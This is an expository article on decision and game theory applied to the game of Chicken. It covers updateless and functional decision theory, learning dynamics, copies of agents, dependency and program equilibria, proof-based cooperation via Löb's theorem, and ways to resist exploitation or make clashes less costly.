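The exponential rule described earlier, which makes policies with lower payoffs rare without excluding them, gives the same result. As λ grows, every symmetric solution approaches the equilibrium in which 7/13 of players are committed. Commitment could disappear only if punishers outnumbered yielding players. Players who always swerve are at least as common as punishers, so they would outnumber yielding players too. This is impossible, because yielding would then have a higher payoff than always swerving, and the rule would make it more common.

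### Whether any policy is best

Vladimir Slepnev replied to Demski that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player does best depends on who else exists, and so does any theory of how to choose the best player. The table supports this, since no row does best in every column. The best reply to a committed player is to yield or always swerve, the best reply to a punisher is to yield, and the best reply to a yielding player is to commit. Slepnev still thinks that UDT solves part of the problem, and he asked for precise toy examples of the rest. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he had pointed out that the difficulty disappears if all players have the same utility function. Players in Chicken do not, since one player's best outcome is the other's second worst.

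Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar case in a comment on Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), a list of open problems that includes game theory between updateless agents. Suppose an ideal decision theory gave a unique outcome in every game. Two agents following it in Chicken would have to get the same result, at most 6 each with the payoffs used here. Yet either agent would lose to a rock that always goes straight, so the rock would appear to be the better player. Kosoy concludes that a good theory has to leave some outcomes open.

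*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) gives a lighter example. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, which no opponent can beat on average. But players who do this never win the world championships. The 2005 winner, a Toronto lawyer, said he read his competitors' minds and didn't believe in planning throws before meeting an opponent.

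Demski accepted that no strategy works against everyone but thought this missed his complaint. A lone decision maker also has no action that is best in every environment, but it does have one that is best given its uncertainty about the environment. He wanted game theory to work the same way, treating other players as ordinary parts of the world. Another commenter saw no need for this, and argued that game theory limits what any kind of reasoning can achieve and applies equally to side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three mating types and don't reason about strategy.

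The policy game shows why Demski's request is hard to meet. Suppose each player's prior makes the other's four policies equally likely. Yielding and always swerving are then worth 4 each, and the other two policies are worth 3.5. Each player can pick a best policy given its uncertainty, just as a lone decision maker would. But if both choose to yield, they crash, because each had assumed that the other picks a policy at random when it was actually doing the same calculation.

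One commenter suggested that an updateless agent should crash into an opponent who commits in order to exploit it, because a clever player who foresaw the crash wouldn't have committed. The commenter then gave a formal version, in which the agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove. In Chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that the other player will swerve. It can't prove this about a copy of itself, so two copies both swerve and get 6 each.

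The reply was that a human could make this agent swerve by going straight, just as the human in the number-writing game wins by writing 9. The first commenter agreed that the human would win if she assumed that the agent's proof system was consistent. The formal agent therefore doesn't carry out the crash that was supposed to protect it. Two copies of it also aren't in equilibrium, because either copy could get 7 by always going straight instead.

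### How players find an equilibrium

Game theorists call the problem of which equilibrium to expect when a game has several *equilibrium selection*. When players move in turn, one standard remedy is to discard any equilibrium that relies on a threat a player wouldn't carry out. This helps little with updateless players, because they would carry out their threats.

The usual alternative is to assume that the players have learned what to expect from repeated play. In *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response to it. Shoham and colleagues report a proof that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in almost all two-player games with two actions each, including Chicken.

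Suppose each player starts as if it had seen the other swerve once, and swerves when it is indifferent. Both go straight and crash in the first round, swerve in the next two, and repeat this pattern forever. Each player goes straight a third of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they always do it in the same rounds. They therefore crash in a third of all rounds instead of a ninth, and average 4. The starting beliefs also decide who wins. If one player had started out expecting the other to go straight, it would have swerved in every round.

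Other learning rules avoid the repeated crashes. In *regret matching*, a player favours actions that would have earned more in the past than what it actually did. Shoham and colleagues note that when everyone uses this rule, the pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In Chicken, that set includes both outcomes in which one player gets 7 and the other gets 2, so the rule narrows the possible outcomes but doesn't determine who gives way.

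A population can learn too, if successful policies spread. In the *replicator dynamics* that Shoham and colleagues describe, players meet at random, and a policy grows more common when it earns more than the average. Suppose a population playing the four-policy game starts at an equilibrium with no committed players and more than enough punishers to deter commitment. If a few committed players appear by accident, they do badly and die out. Until they do, punishers earn slightly less than players who always swerve, so the punishers' share falls, and nothing later restores it. After enough accidents, punishers make up less than a third of the population. Committed players then earn more than the average, and the population moves towards the equilibrium with 7/13 committed. That equilibrium is stable in the sense that any small group of newcomers with a different mix of policies would do worse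 than the players already there.

### Learning and teaching

All these rules treat the other player as something to learn about. Shoham and colleagues argue that learning can't be separated from teaching when several agents adapt to each other. They illustrate this with the following game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player 1 more than Up, whatever the column player chooses. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, the column player learns to choose Left, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and they get 3 and 2 respectively.

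The same thing can happen in Chicken. Suppose a player using fictitious play has seen its opponent swerve 100 times, so it expects another swerve and goes straight. If the opponent now starts going straight too, they will crash about fifty times before the player's estimate of the chance that the opponent goes straight passes 1/3 and the player begins to swerve. The opponent gives up about 100 during the crashes, since it could have had 2 in each of those rounds by swerving. After that it gets 5 more per round than it would have had by swerving, so it makes up the loss within about twenty rounds.

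A reader of Demski's 2018 post suggested preventing this by letting players learn from earlier rounds without choosing strategies that depend on them. Demski replied that the distinction wouldn't hold, because a learning method could itself check whether going straight makes the other player learn to swerve.

Once players can teach each other, repetition greatly enlarges the set of equilibria. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that if players care enough about the future, nearly any pair of average payoffs is possible in equilibrium as long as each exceeds what that player can secure alone. In Chicken, a player can secure 2 by always swerving. In one equilibrium, both players swerve in every round, and each threatens to go straight in all later rounds if the other ever goes straight. A player who goes straight gains 1 in that round but loses 4 in each later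 round, so the threat works if the chance of another round is at least 1/5. But if another round is nearly certain, the same threat can sustain a pattern in which the players crash in 65 rounds out of every 100 and both swerve in the other 35, for an average of 2.1 each.

An updateless player still has the same problem, because it chooses a policy for the whole series before the first round. If its prior is that the other player learns, the best policy may be to go straight every time and wait for the other to give way. If both players have this prior and choose this policy, they will crash in every round. They can observe each crash, but their policies don't depend on it. Either could have chosen a more cooperative policy, but only without knowing what the other had chosen.

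### Imagined rounds

A one-shot game has no earlier rounds to learn from, but Demski argues in a 2018 post that the players can use simpler problems as earlier rounds. An agent forecasts what will happen by examining similar problems small enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. It can therefore use strategies designed for repeated games, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move.

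Demski's 2019 post finds the same structure in programs that look for proofs. FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates. One can calculate its behaviour in steps, where a statement counts as proved at a given step if it held at every earlier one. The first step has no earlier steps, so the other program's cooperation counts as proved and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until the other program defects, then defects at every later step. In a repeated game this strategy is called grim trigger.

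The proof-searching agent for Chicken also fits this description. When it plays a copy of itself, both go straight at the first step, because neither has yet failed to swerve. At every later step both swerve, because each takes into account that the other went straight at the first. They settle on swerving, so that is their actual choice. The first-step crash is only imagined, but they learn from it what players in fictitious play learn from a real crash.

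The folk theorem applies to imagined rounds as it does to real ones, so they allow bad equilibria as well as good ones. Imagined rounds also depend on the players imagining compatible histories, and a commenter on the 2018 post noted that agents may be neither able nor motivated to do so. An agent predicts the other player better if it is later in logical time, but in Chicken it may prefer to be earlier so that the other player has to respond to it.

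The idea that agents can learn about each other in this way has some formal support. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* relates the play of agents that use such algorithms to correlated equilibria. Demski cautions that these agents consider only the payoff of the current decision and ignore its effect on what the other player learns, which can leave them worse off even in that decision.

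He concludes that finding an equilibrium requires learning, though perhaps only learning about logical facts. He describes this as an intuition, far from a proof. In some models agents can reach equilibria without learning, but he finds those models artificial.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, had already tried a compromise. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the inductor's early beliefs to choose a policy. That policy determines how the agent uses the better beliefs it gets from a longer run. This handles several single-agent puzzles, including counterfactual mugging and Agent Simulates Predictor, but Demski found no principled way to decide how long the first stage should last. He left open how two such agents would behave, and expected their behaviour to change dramatically if their first stages differed in length.

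Kosoy has outlined another approach, which was unpublished when she described it. Each agent starts by demanding the highest payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demand until the players' demands are compatible. Two identical agents playing Chicken with the payoffs used here would both come down to 6 and swerve. An agent that lowers its demand more slowly than the other gets more. If it held out for 6.5, for example, the other would have to come down to 4, and they would randomise equally between both swerving and the slower agent winning. Kosoy notes that if the agents can also learn how quickly to lower their demands, their choice of pace resembles Chicken, where bargaining slowly is like going straight and bargaining fast is like swerving.

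## Copies, similar players and shared goals

Kosoy's two identical agents both swerve because they lower their demands at the same pace. Exact copies can reach the same result without bargaining, since whatever one does, the other does too. Players who share only a decision theory are much less closely connected. They may run different programs, start from different priors or have different amounts of computing time, so they may act differently. Players who receive the same payoff in every outcome have no conflict to resolve, even if their programs have nothing in common.

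### Exact copies

If both players in Chicken run the same deterministic program and have the same information, the only possible outcomes are a crash, which gives each player 0, and mutual swerving, which gives each player 6. An updateless agent that knows it faces a copy therefore swerves.

Randomising doesn't help. If each copy independently goes straight with probability p, each expects

7p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)² = 6 − 3p − 3p²,

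which is highest when p is 0.

Mutual swerving is still not a Nash equilibrium, but a copy cannot go straight while the other swerves. The result depends on the other player being a copy, because a different program that knew its opponent would swerve could go straight and leave that opponent with a payoff of 2.

Suppose the payoff for winning rises from 7 to 11 and the others stay the same. Mutual swerving still gives each copy 6, but if one goes straight and the other swerves, they average 6.5. The copies can't arrange this reliably because nothing distinguishes them. If each independently goes straight with probability p, its expected payoff is 6 + p − 7p², which reaches a maximum of about 6.04 when p is 1/14.

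Suppose a coin toss labels one copy A and the other B, and each learns its own label. The policy "go straight as A, swerve as B" has an expected payoff of 6.5 for a copy that doesn't yet know its label. It is a Nash equilibrium, since A gets 11 rather than 6 by going straight and B gets 2 rather than 0 by swerving. With the original payoffs the policy would average only 4.5, so the copies would do better to ignore their labels and both swerve. The policy does better than both swerving only if the payoff for winning is more than 10.

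### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1.0, can miss the policy that uses the labels. *UDT1.01* quotes Dai explaining that he had implicitly assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy, and then found an apparent counterexample.

In the labelled game, for example, a copy that receives the label A asks what would follow if its program returned "straight" on input A. The answer depends on what the program returns on input B, which the question doesn't specify. Let r be the probability the copy gives to the program going straight on B. Because the copy had an even chance of either label, its expected payoff under its prior is the average of the two copies' payoffs. Going straight on A is therefore worth 6.5(1 − r), and swerving is worth 6.5r + 6(1 − r) = 6 + 0.5r. Going straight is better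 only if r is below 1/14.

If the program has no reason to treat the labels differently, a copy that receives label B will use the same r. Both copies then crash if r is below 1/14 and swerve if it is above.

Version 1.1 avoids this by comparing complete policies. Always going straight is worth 0, always swerving is worth 6, and the two policies that give the labels different actions are each worth 6.5. Copies break this tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy, and one goes straight while the other swerves.

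Functional decision theory faces a similar objection. It tells an agent to choose the output that works best wherever its decision function is computed, but what this requires is less clear when two copies of the function have received different information. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its clone, who are randomly assigned the roles of guard and inmate. The inmate's payoff comes first.

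| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Each player learns its role. Under the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the guard considers changing only what the function returns for a guard. It treats what the function returns for an inmate as fixed, because that is a separate output, and so it defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they get 0 and −1. With a policy of cooperating in either role, they would have got 4 and 3, so an agent that expected to play this game would want to commit to that policy rather than to functional decision theory.

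One could object that the guard's and the inmate's outputs both depend on some shared computation. The author replies that the theory evaluates an output by intervening on it, which cuts its connection to whatever produced it. Changing the guard's output therefore doesn't change the shared computation or, through it, the inmate's output.

A commenter pointed to the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses policies. The author agreed that this version solves the problem but was a little disappointed that the paper's main formula doesn't use it.

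The example also seems to work only if the guard counts just the guard's payoffs, although the author assumes that the theory assesses outcomes without updating. An agent that gave itself an even chance of being in either role would average the two payoffs. The guard's cooperation raises that average from 0.5 to 3.5 if the inmate cooperates, and from −0.5 to 0.5 if the inmate defects. Such an agent would cooperate even if it chose one action at a time. Labelled Chicken is a better example of what version 1.1 adds, because the averaging is already included there and the copies can still fail to coordinate.

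### Players with the same payoffs

Before they learn their labels, copies have a common goal because each wants to maximise the average of the two payoffs. Slepnev observed that players with a common goal don't need to be copies. If all players have the same utility function, everyone using updateless decision theory is a Nash equilibrium and gives them the highest expected utility they can get.

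To prove this, suppose the players also have the same prior, and let V(f₁, …, fₙ) be the expected utility they all receive if player 1 follows policy f₁, player 2 follows f₂, and so on. They choose the combination of policies that maximizes V. If one player then switches to another policy, V can't increase, and since V is that player's expected utility, the player doesn't gain by switching. For the same reason, no other combination would give any player more.

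If the two players in Chicken pooled their payoffs and split them equally, each would get 6 when both swerved. If one went straight instead, each would get 4.5, so neither would want to switch. Without pooling, the player who switches raises their own payoff and lowers the other's, and the proof no longer applies.

The players must also choose the same combination when several are equally good. If winning pays 11 and they pool their payoffs, it doesn't matter which of them goes straight, but they crash if each picks itself. Slepnev's informal version of the rule is to follow the simplest of the best equilibria. He first thought this removed the need to assume that the others use the theory too. A commenter replied that following the rule may be a mistake if the others have settled on something else. Slepnev accepted that the result justifies the assumption rather than making it unnecessary,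 but he remained unsure about the idea.

If the players have no labels and must use the same strategy, they can't reach the payoff of 6.5 in this pooled game. The best strategy they can share is still a Nash equilibrium. If both used a strategy s and one player could raise the common payoff by switching to t, then both could switch to t with a small probability ε. They would gain about 2ε times that improvement, while the chance that both switched would be only ε². For a small enough ε, both would be better off, so s would not be the best shared strategy. In the pooled game, the best shared strategy is to go straight with probability 1/14, so this is an equilibrium, even though its payoff is only 6.04.

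Slepnev suggested extending the idea to players with different goals if a group of them can together secure each member's highest payoff. The players in Chicken can't do this, since no outcome gives both of them the highest payoff of 7.

### Players who are only similar

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that two players who use the same theory and receive the same information may not behave like copies, because real agents can only approximate an ideal theory and will probably do so in different ways. For example, one might estimate expected payoffs from random samples while the other relies on rules of thumb, in which case they are running different algorithms.

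Whether this matters depends on how an agent works out the consequences of its choice. A causal-style agent uses *logical counterfactuals*, which describe what would happen if its algorithm returned a different output from the one it actually returns. If the other player runs a different approximation, that player's output isn't among the consequences, so the agent treats it as fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents then defect.

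The proposed repair uses conditional probabilities. An agent's own choice is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what another agent that approximates the theory will do. If the evidence is strong enough, the agent cooperates. This version is still updateless because it calculates the conditional probabilities from the prior.

In Chicken the two methods give different thresholds. A causal-style agent gives the other player the same chance of going straight whichever action it considers, and goes straight if that chance is below 1/3. Two similar agents who each expect the other to swerve would therefore crash. Under conditional reasoning, let a be the chance that the other goes straight if the agent does, and b the chance that the other goes straight if the agent swerves. Going straight is worth 7(1 − a) and swerving is worth 6 − 4b. If the other is certain to swerve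 when the agent does, b is 0 and swerving is better when a is above 1/7, so a fairly weak resemblance could be enough for both to swerve.

The author considers several ways to rescue the causal-style version:

- The two players might happen to use exactly the same approximation. The author thinks this too unlikely, since there may be infinitely many approximations and the slightest difference would break the connection.
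- They might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases and approximate it elsewhere. They would then have to draw the line between simple and difficult cases in the same place.
- Each might act as if it were the ideal agent, whose reasoning all approximations try to follow. But an ideal agent would defect against an opponent that was going to cooperate because it imagined itself to be ideal. If both players imitate that agent, they both defect.

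The repair also has limits. Agents with little computing power may not notice that their choices are related, and agents that start from simple principles and develop separately may not be similar enough. Unequal roles are another difficulty. One proposed solution is for players to choose a policy as if they might have been on either side, but this works only if their priors give enough weight to having been the other player.

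In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe an agent that cooperates because its twin runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm. The post on realistic twins says this doesn't explain why an approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares do acknowledge that a full specification of functional decision theory needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. A commenter on the post argues that treating two programs as one is a modelling choice, which an agent can make whenever doing so gives good predictions. On that view, a small difference in code needn't break the connection between the programs, but the agent still has to decide how much similarity is enough.

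### Dependency equilibria

Conditional reasoning also leads to a different idea of equilibrium. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed *dependency equilibrium* in 2003, and Chicken was among his examples. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, develop the theory further. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution p over combinations of actions. Every action s that a player takes with positive probability must satisfy

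Σ u(s, o) p(o | s) ≥ Σ u(s′, o) p(o | s′)

for every alternative s′, where u is the player's payoff and the sums run over the other player's actions o.

In a correlated equilibrium, a player whose signal tells it to take action s uses the same beliefs about the other player's action, p(o | s), to evaluate both s and any alternative s′. In a dependency equilibrium, its beliefs change with the action it considers, so it uses p(o | s) to evaluate s and p(o | s′) to evaluate s′. If it never takes s′, then p(o | s′) is undefined, so Spohn uses a limit of distributions in which every action has positive probability.

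The following distribution is a dependency equilibrium of Chicken:

| | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 2/27 | 5/27 |
| **Swerve** | 5/27 | 15/27 |

When one player goes straight, the other swerves with probability 5/7, so going straight has an expected payoff of 5. When one player swerves, the other swerves with probability 3/4, so swerving also has an expected payoff of 5. This joint distribution isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to swerve could go straight instead and expect 7 × 3/4 = 5.25. The three-card correlated equilibrium described earlier also gives each player 5 on average, but it isn't a dependency equilibrium, because going straight has an expected payoff of 7 there and swerving only 4.

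Mutual swerving is a dependency equilibrium if, should one player ever go straight, the other would also go straight with probability at least 1/7. Spohn and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. They show that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Mutual swerving qualifies because it gives each player 6, while the mixed Nash equilibrium, which is a dependency equilibrium, gives each 14/3.

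There are many worse equilibria. Symmetric dependency equilibria of Chicken can give each player any payoff from 2 to 6. When the payoff is 2, the players crash with probability 5/9, each wins with probability 2/9, and they never both swerve. Swerving guarantees a player at least 2 however the two choices are related, so no dependency equilibrium can give a player less than that or make a crash certain.

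One-sided victories are also dependency equilibria. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that in games with two players and two actions each, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition. This result depends on how the definition treats actions with probability zero. The paper also notes that a slightly stricter definition would exclude some Nash equilibria, and *Dependency equilibria* (2024), a mathematical study of these boundary cases, proposes two alternative definitions. Players who reason conditionally therefore still need a way to choose between mutual swerving and the alternatives.

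Spohn and colleagues argue that two players' choices can be related without either causing the other, because both may have a common cause. This is their reply to the common objection that a player who reasons this way is engaging in magical thinking, as if its action could influence someone in another room. In the original story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the criminals have a long history together and may have influenced each other's thinking before the police separated them. Causal decision theorists usually evaluate a choice as if it were free of such earlier causes, but Spohn answers that a choice comes from the agent's beliefs and desires, which have causes of their own. How strongly the players' choices in Chicken are related is therefore a question of fact, and the common cause has to be strong enough for the relationship to exceed the 1/7 threshold.

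*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same idea in a framework for agents that learn together. The agents predict their own behaviour as part of the world, and the paper proves that every dependency equilibrium of a one-shot game can be written as one of the framework's correlated embedded equilibria. Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about similar agents, so it doesn't need a theory of logical counterfactuals.

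### Superrationality and perfect prediction

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players could cooperate without being copies. In his view, if reasoning alone determines the right answer to a symmetric game, every ideal reasoner will find it. *Superrational* players therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, and choose the best. They cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and swerve in Chicken.

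*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends this reasoning to games that aren't symmetric. It uses counterfactuals rather than conditional probabilities, but drops the usual assumption that the other player would have done the same thing whatever one chose. Instead, it assumes that the players would have predicted each other correctly and acted rationally even if one of them had chosen differently.

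Fourny calls the resulting solution the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, as distinct from the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, a related solution for games in which players take turns. To find it, one works out the payoff each player can guarantee, removes every outcome that gives some player less than their guaranteed payoff, and repeats this with the outcomes that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual cooperation. Fourny proves that a game without tied payoffs has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In symmetric games, the equilibrium agrees with Hofstadter's answer whenever the equilibrium exists.

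It doesn't exist in Chicken. With the payoffs used here, each player can guarantee 2 by swerving, so the first round removes the crash. A player who goes straight can then only meet a swerver, which guarantees 7. No outcome gives both players 7, so the second round removes all the remaining outcomes.

Mutual swerving fails because each player has ruled out a crash, and so concludes that if it had gone straight, the other would have swerved. A superrational player expects the other to go straight whenever it does, so it still considers a crash possible and has a reason to swerve. The sequential version avoids this problem and always has a solution, because the order of moves determines which player has to respond to the other.

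## Commitments that depend on the other's commitment

Players who aren't copies can still link their choices if each can commit to a rule that depends on the other's rule. The four-policy game allowed only a crude version of this, because each player learned a single fact about its opponent. If players can read each other's whole policy, they can threaten any opponent that tries to win.

### Program equilibrium

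In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that plays on its behalf. Each program can read the other's source code before it chooses an action. The payoffs are those of the original game. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the moves are programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, although McAfee had described a program of this kind in 1984.

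In Chicken, a player could submit the program "Swerve if the other player's program is identical to this one, and otherwise go straight." If both players submit it, both swerve and get 6. If only one does, that player goes straight, so the other gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Neither player can therefore gain by switching programs, even though mutual swerving isn't an equilibrium of Chicken itself.

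The program only compares two pieces of text, so it never has to work out what the other program will do. It needs a copy of its own code for the comparison, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that programs can reproduce their own source code.

This program gets 6 against itself, while every other program gets at most 2 against it, so unlike the punishing policy in the four-policy game, it isn't weakly dominated. A player who expects the other player to submit it does better by submitting it too, even if there is a small chance that the other player submits something else by mistake.

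Players don't need to be updateless to use such programs. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that an agent who considers only the causal effects of its actions can also submit one, because programs that read each other's code affect each other causally. For an updateless player, a program is a policy that takes the other player's policy as its input.

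Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, similar to the one for repeated games. A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if the players could reach it by some combination of actions, possibly random. By the theorem, a program equilibrium can support any feasible pair that gives each player at least what it could guarantee by itself, which in Chicken is at least 2.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* notes that Tennenholtz's theorem covers mixed strategies, in which players randomise independently, and that Kalai and colleagues extended it to correlated play. The original theorem is enough for Chicken, where independent randomising can produce every feasible pair of payoffs. For example, the programs can support 6.5 for the first player and 4 for the second by checking whether they match. If they match, the first goes straight half the time and the second swerves;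 otherwise, both go straight. Programs can support 2.1 each in the same way, although both players could have had 6.

### Programs that don't have to match

Identical code is a demanding requirement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the original will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the copy runs. In Chicken, two such programs would crash if they differed only by a comment.

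*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs such as FairBot that use proofs instead of matching text. A version of FairBot for Chicken would swerve if it could prove that the other program swerves against it, and otherwise go straight. This reverses the rule of the proof-searching agent described earlier, which went straight if it could prove that the other player would swerve.

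When two of these programs meet, both swerve, even though each swerves only if it first proves that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove that a statement S is true if S is provable, then the system can prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs swerve. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other swerves, and so both would swerve. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S, and both programs find the proof and swerve.

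A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Duclaux and colleagues report that two copies of such a program still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the search limit is large enough. The programs don't need an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to searches of limited length.

In Chicken this also gives a program equilibrium, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. If a player switches to a program that goes straight, the proof-based program can't prove that the new program swerves, so they crash. If the new program swerves, its player gets 6 if the proof-based program finds a proof of this and 2 if it doesn't, which is no better than the 6 they would get without switching.

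The proof-based program still needs the other's full source code, which Duclaux and colleagues consider a strong assumption. It also needs enough time to find the proof. If the opponent's code is too complicated to analyse, the program will go straight even against an opponent that was going to swerve.

A program can also simulate the other program instead of proving things about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, until one program cooperates without simulating anything. The programs above it copy this choice, so both players cooperate.

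If cooperating means swerving, an opponent that goes straight against this program with probability p averages

6 − (3 − 4ε)p − 3(1 − ε)p².

When ε is small, this is close to what exact copies get when they randomise, and the opponent does best by never going straight. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that programs of this kind can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, even with two players. With three players, each simulation also starts nearly two more on average, so the process may never end.

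Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, let the players watch a single shared simulation of their own game instead. The simulated players watch a simulation too, and at each level there is some chance that no further simulation takes place. The players can't tell whether they are real or simulated, and only the real players' actions determine the payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the folk theorem for repeated games applies. The threat that sustains mutual swerving in repeated Chicken therefore also works here if the chance of a further simulation is at least 1/5. The setup gives a concrete form to Demski's suggestion that players can use imagined games as earlier rounds.

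### Choosing among the equilibria

Suppose one player submits a matching program that gives both players 6, while the other submits one that gives itself 6.5 and its opponent 4. The programs don't match, so both players go straight and crash. Both would have preferred either program's intended outcome to the crash.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a *collective action problem*, the players agree on a better outcome but have individual reasons not to act on it. The post's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which conditional commitments solve because each player can promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. In a *bargaining problem*, such as Chicken, the players want different outcomes, and no alternative to any of these outcomes is better for everyone. Conditional commitments let the players reach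 any of these outcomes, but they still have to choose the same one.

The distinction depends partly on which outcomes players are willing to consider. Programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma can also make one-sided demands. Kovarik and colleagues describe a strategy that requires the other player to cooperate with a defector whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to yield would have to give up 1 unit of payoff to accept mutual swerving, even though it may seem the natural compromise because it is symmetric and has the highest total payoff.

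Proofs and simulations allow for differences in how players write their programs, but the players may still want different outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a proof-based program loses nothing by resisting an unconditional defector, because defecting is its best reply anyway. In Chicken, a program that resists a committed player crashes, when it could have got a payoff of 2 by swerving.

### Resisting a committed player

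A player can discourage its opponent from committing to go straight without crashing every time the opponent does so. Suppose the player goes straight with probability r when it learns that its opponent will go straight, and swerves when it learns that the opponent will swerve. The opponent then gets 7(1 − r) on average by going straight. If r is above 1/7, this is less than the 6 it gets by swerving. At r = 1/7, the player's average payoff against an opponent committed to going straight falls from 2 to 12/7, or about 1.71.

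A player needs less resistance to counter a smaller demand. If the opponent goes straight half the time and the player always swerves, the opponent averages 6.5 and the player averages 4. If the player instead goes straight with probability 1/11, the opponent's average falls to 6, while the player's falls only to about 3.95.

For an updateless player, the value of resisting depends on its prior about opponents. Suppose a fraction s of opponents would know its policy and choose the best reply, while the rest go straight regardless. If the player always swerves, it gets 2 against every opponent. If it resists with probability just above 1/7, it gets 6 against those who respond and about 12/7 against the others. This beats always swerving if s is above 1/15, so partial resistance can be worthwhile even if the player expects most committed opponents to ignore it. A policy of crashing into every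 committed opponent beats always swerving only if s is above 1/3.

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists other outcomes it would accept, each worse for both players than the last. If 100 each is fair, it might accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then 96 and 98. The other player makes a similar list, and they settle on an outcome that both accept. A player who demands more than the other considers fair gains nothing, but an honest disagreement about fairness doesn't have to end in the worst outcome. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

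The calculation for Chicken used 6 each as the fair outcome, but the method doesn't require this. A player who thought it fair to get 7 while its opponent got 2 could treat a request for mutual swerving as exploitation and resist that too. Each player's idea of fairness therefore acts as a bargaining demand, and when these ideas conflict, both players may get lower payoffs even if neither is trying to exploit the other.

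*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that committing to a fair demand solves bargaining only if nearly all players choose the same fair demand or the other player gives its best reply to one's policy. It argues that neither is plausible. Players may reason differently about bargaining even if they share a decision theory. A player who resists exploitation by refusing to give its best reply to others' commitments also can't be confident that its opponent will give its best reply. If its opponent isn't paying attention to its policy, resisting only causes more crashes.

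### Making a clash cost less

Another approach leaves the players' demands as they are and changes what happens when those demands conflict. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the players act that does this however they would otherwise have played. For example, two sides that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who let representatives play for them and can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do.

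Suppose both players in Chicken submit programs with an extra clause that applies only if both programs contain it and the players would otherwise crash. The clause uses a shared random draw to make both players swerve a third of the time and lets them crash the rest of the time. This raises each player's expected payoff in those cases from 0 to 2 and leaves every other outcome unchanged.

If the players go straight as often as before, both benefit. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, where they crash one time in nine, each player's average payoff rises from about 4.67 to 4.89. In the four-policy equilibrium with a 31 percent crash rate, it rises from about 3.23 to 3.86.

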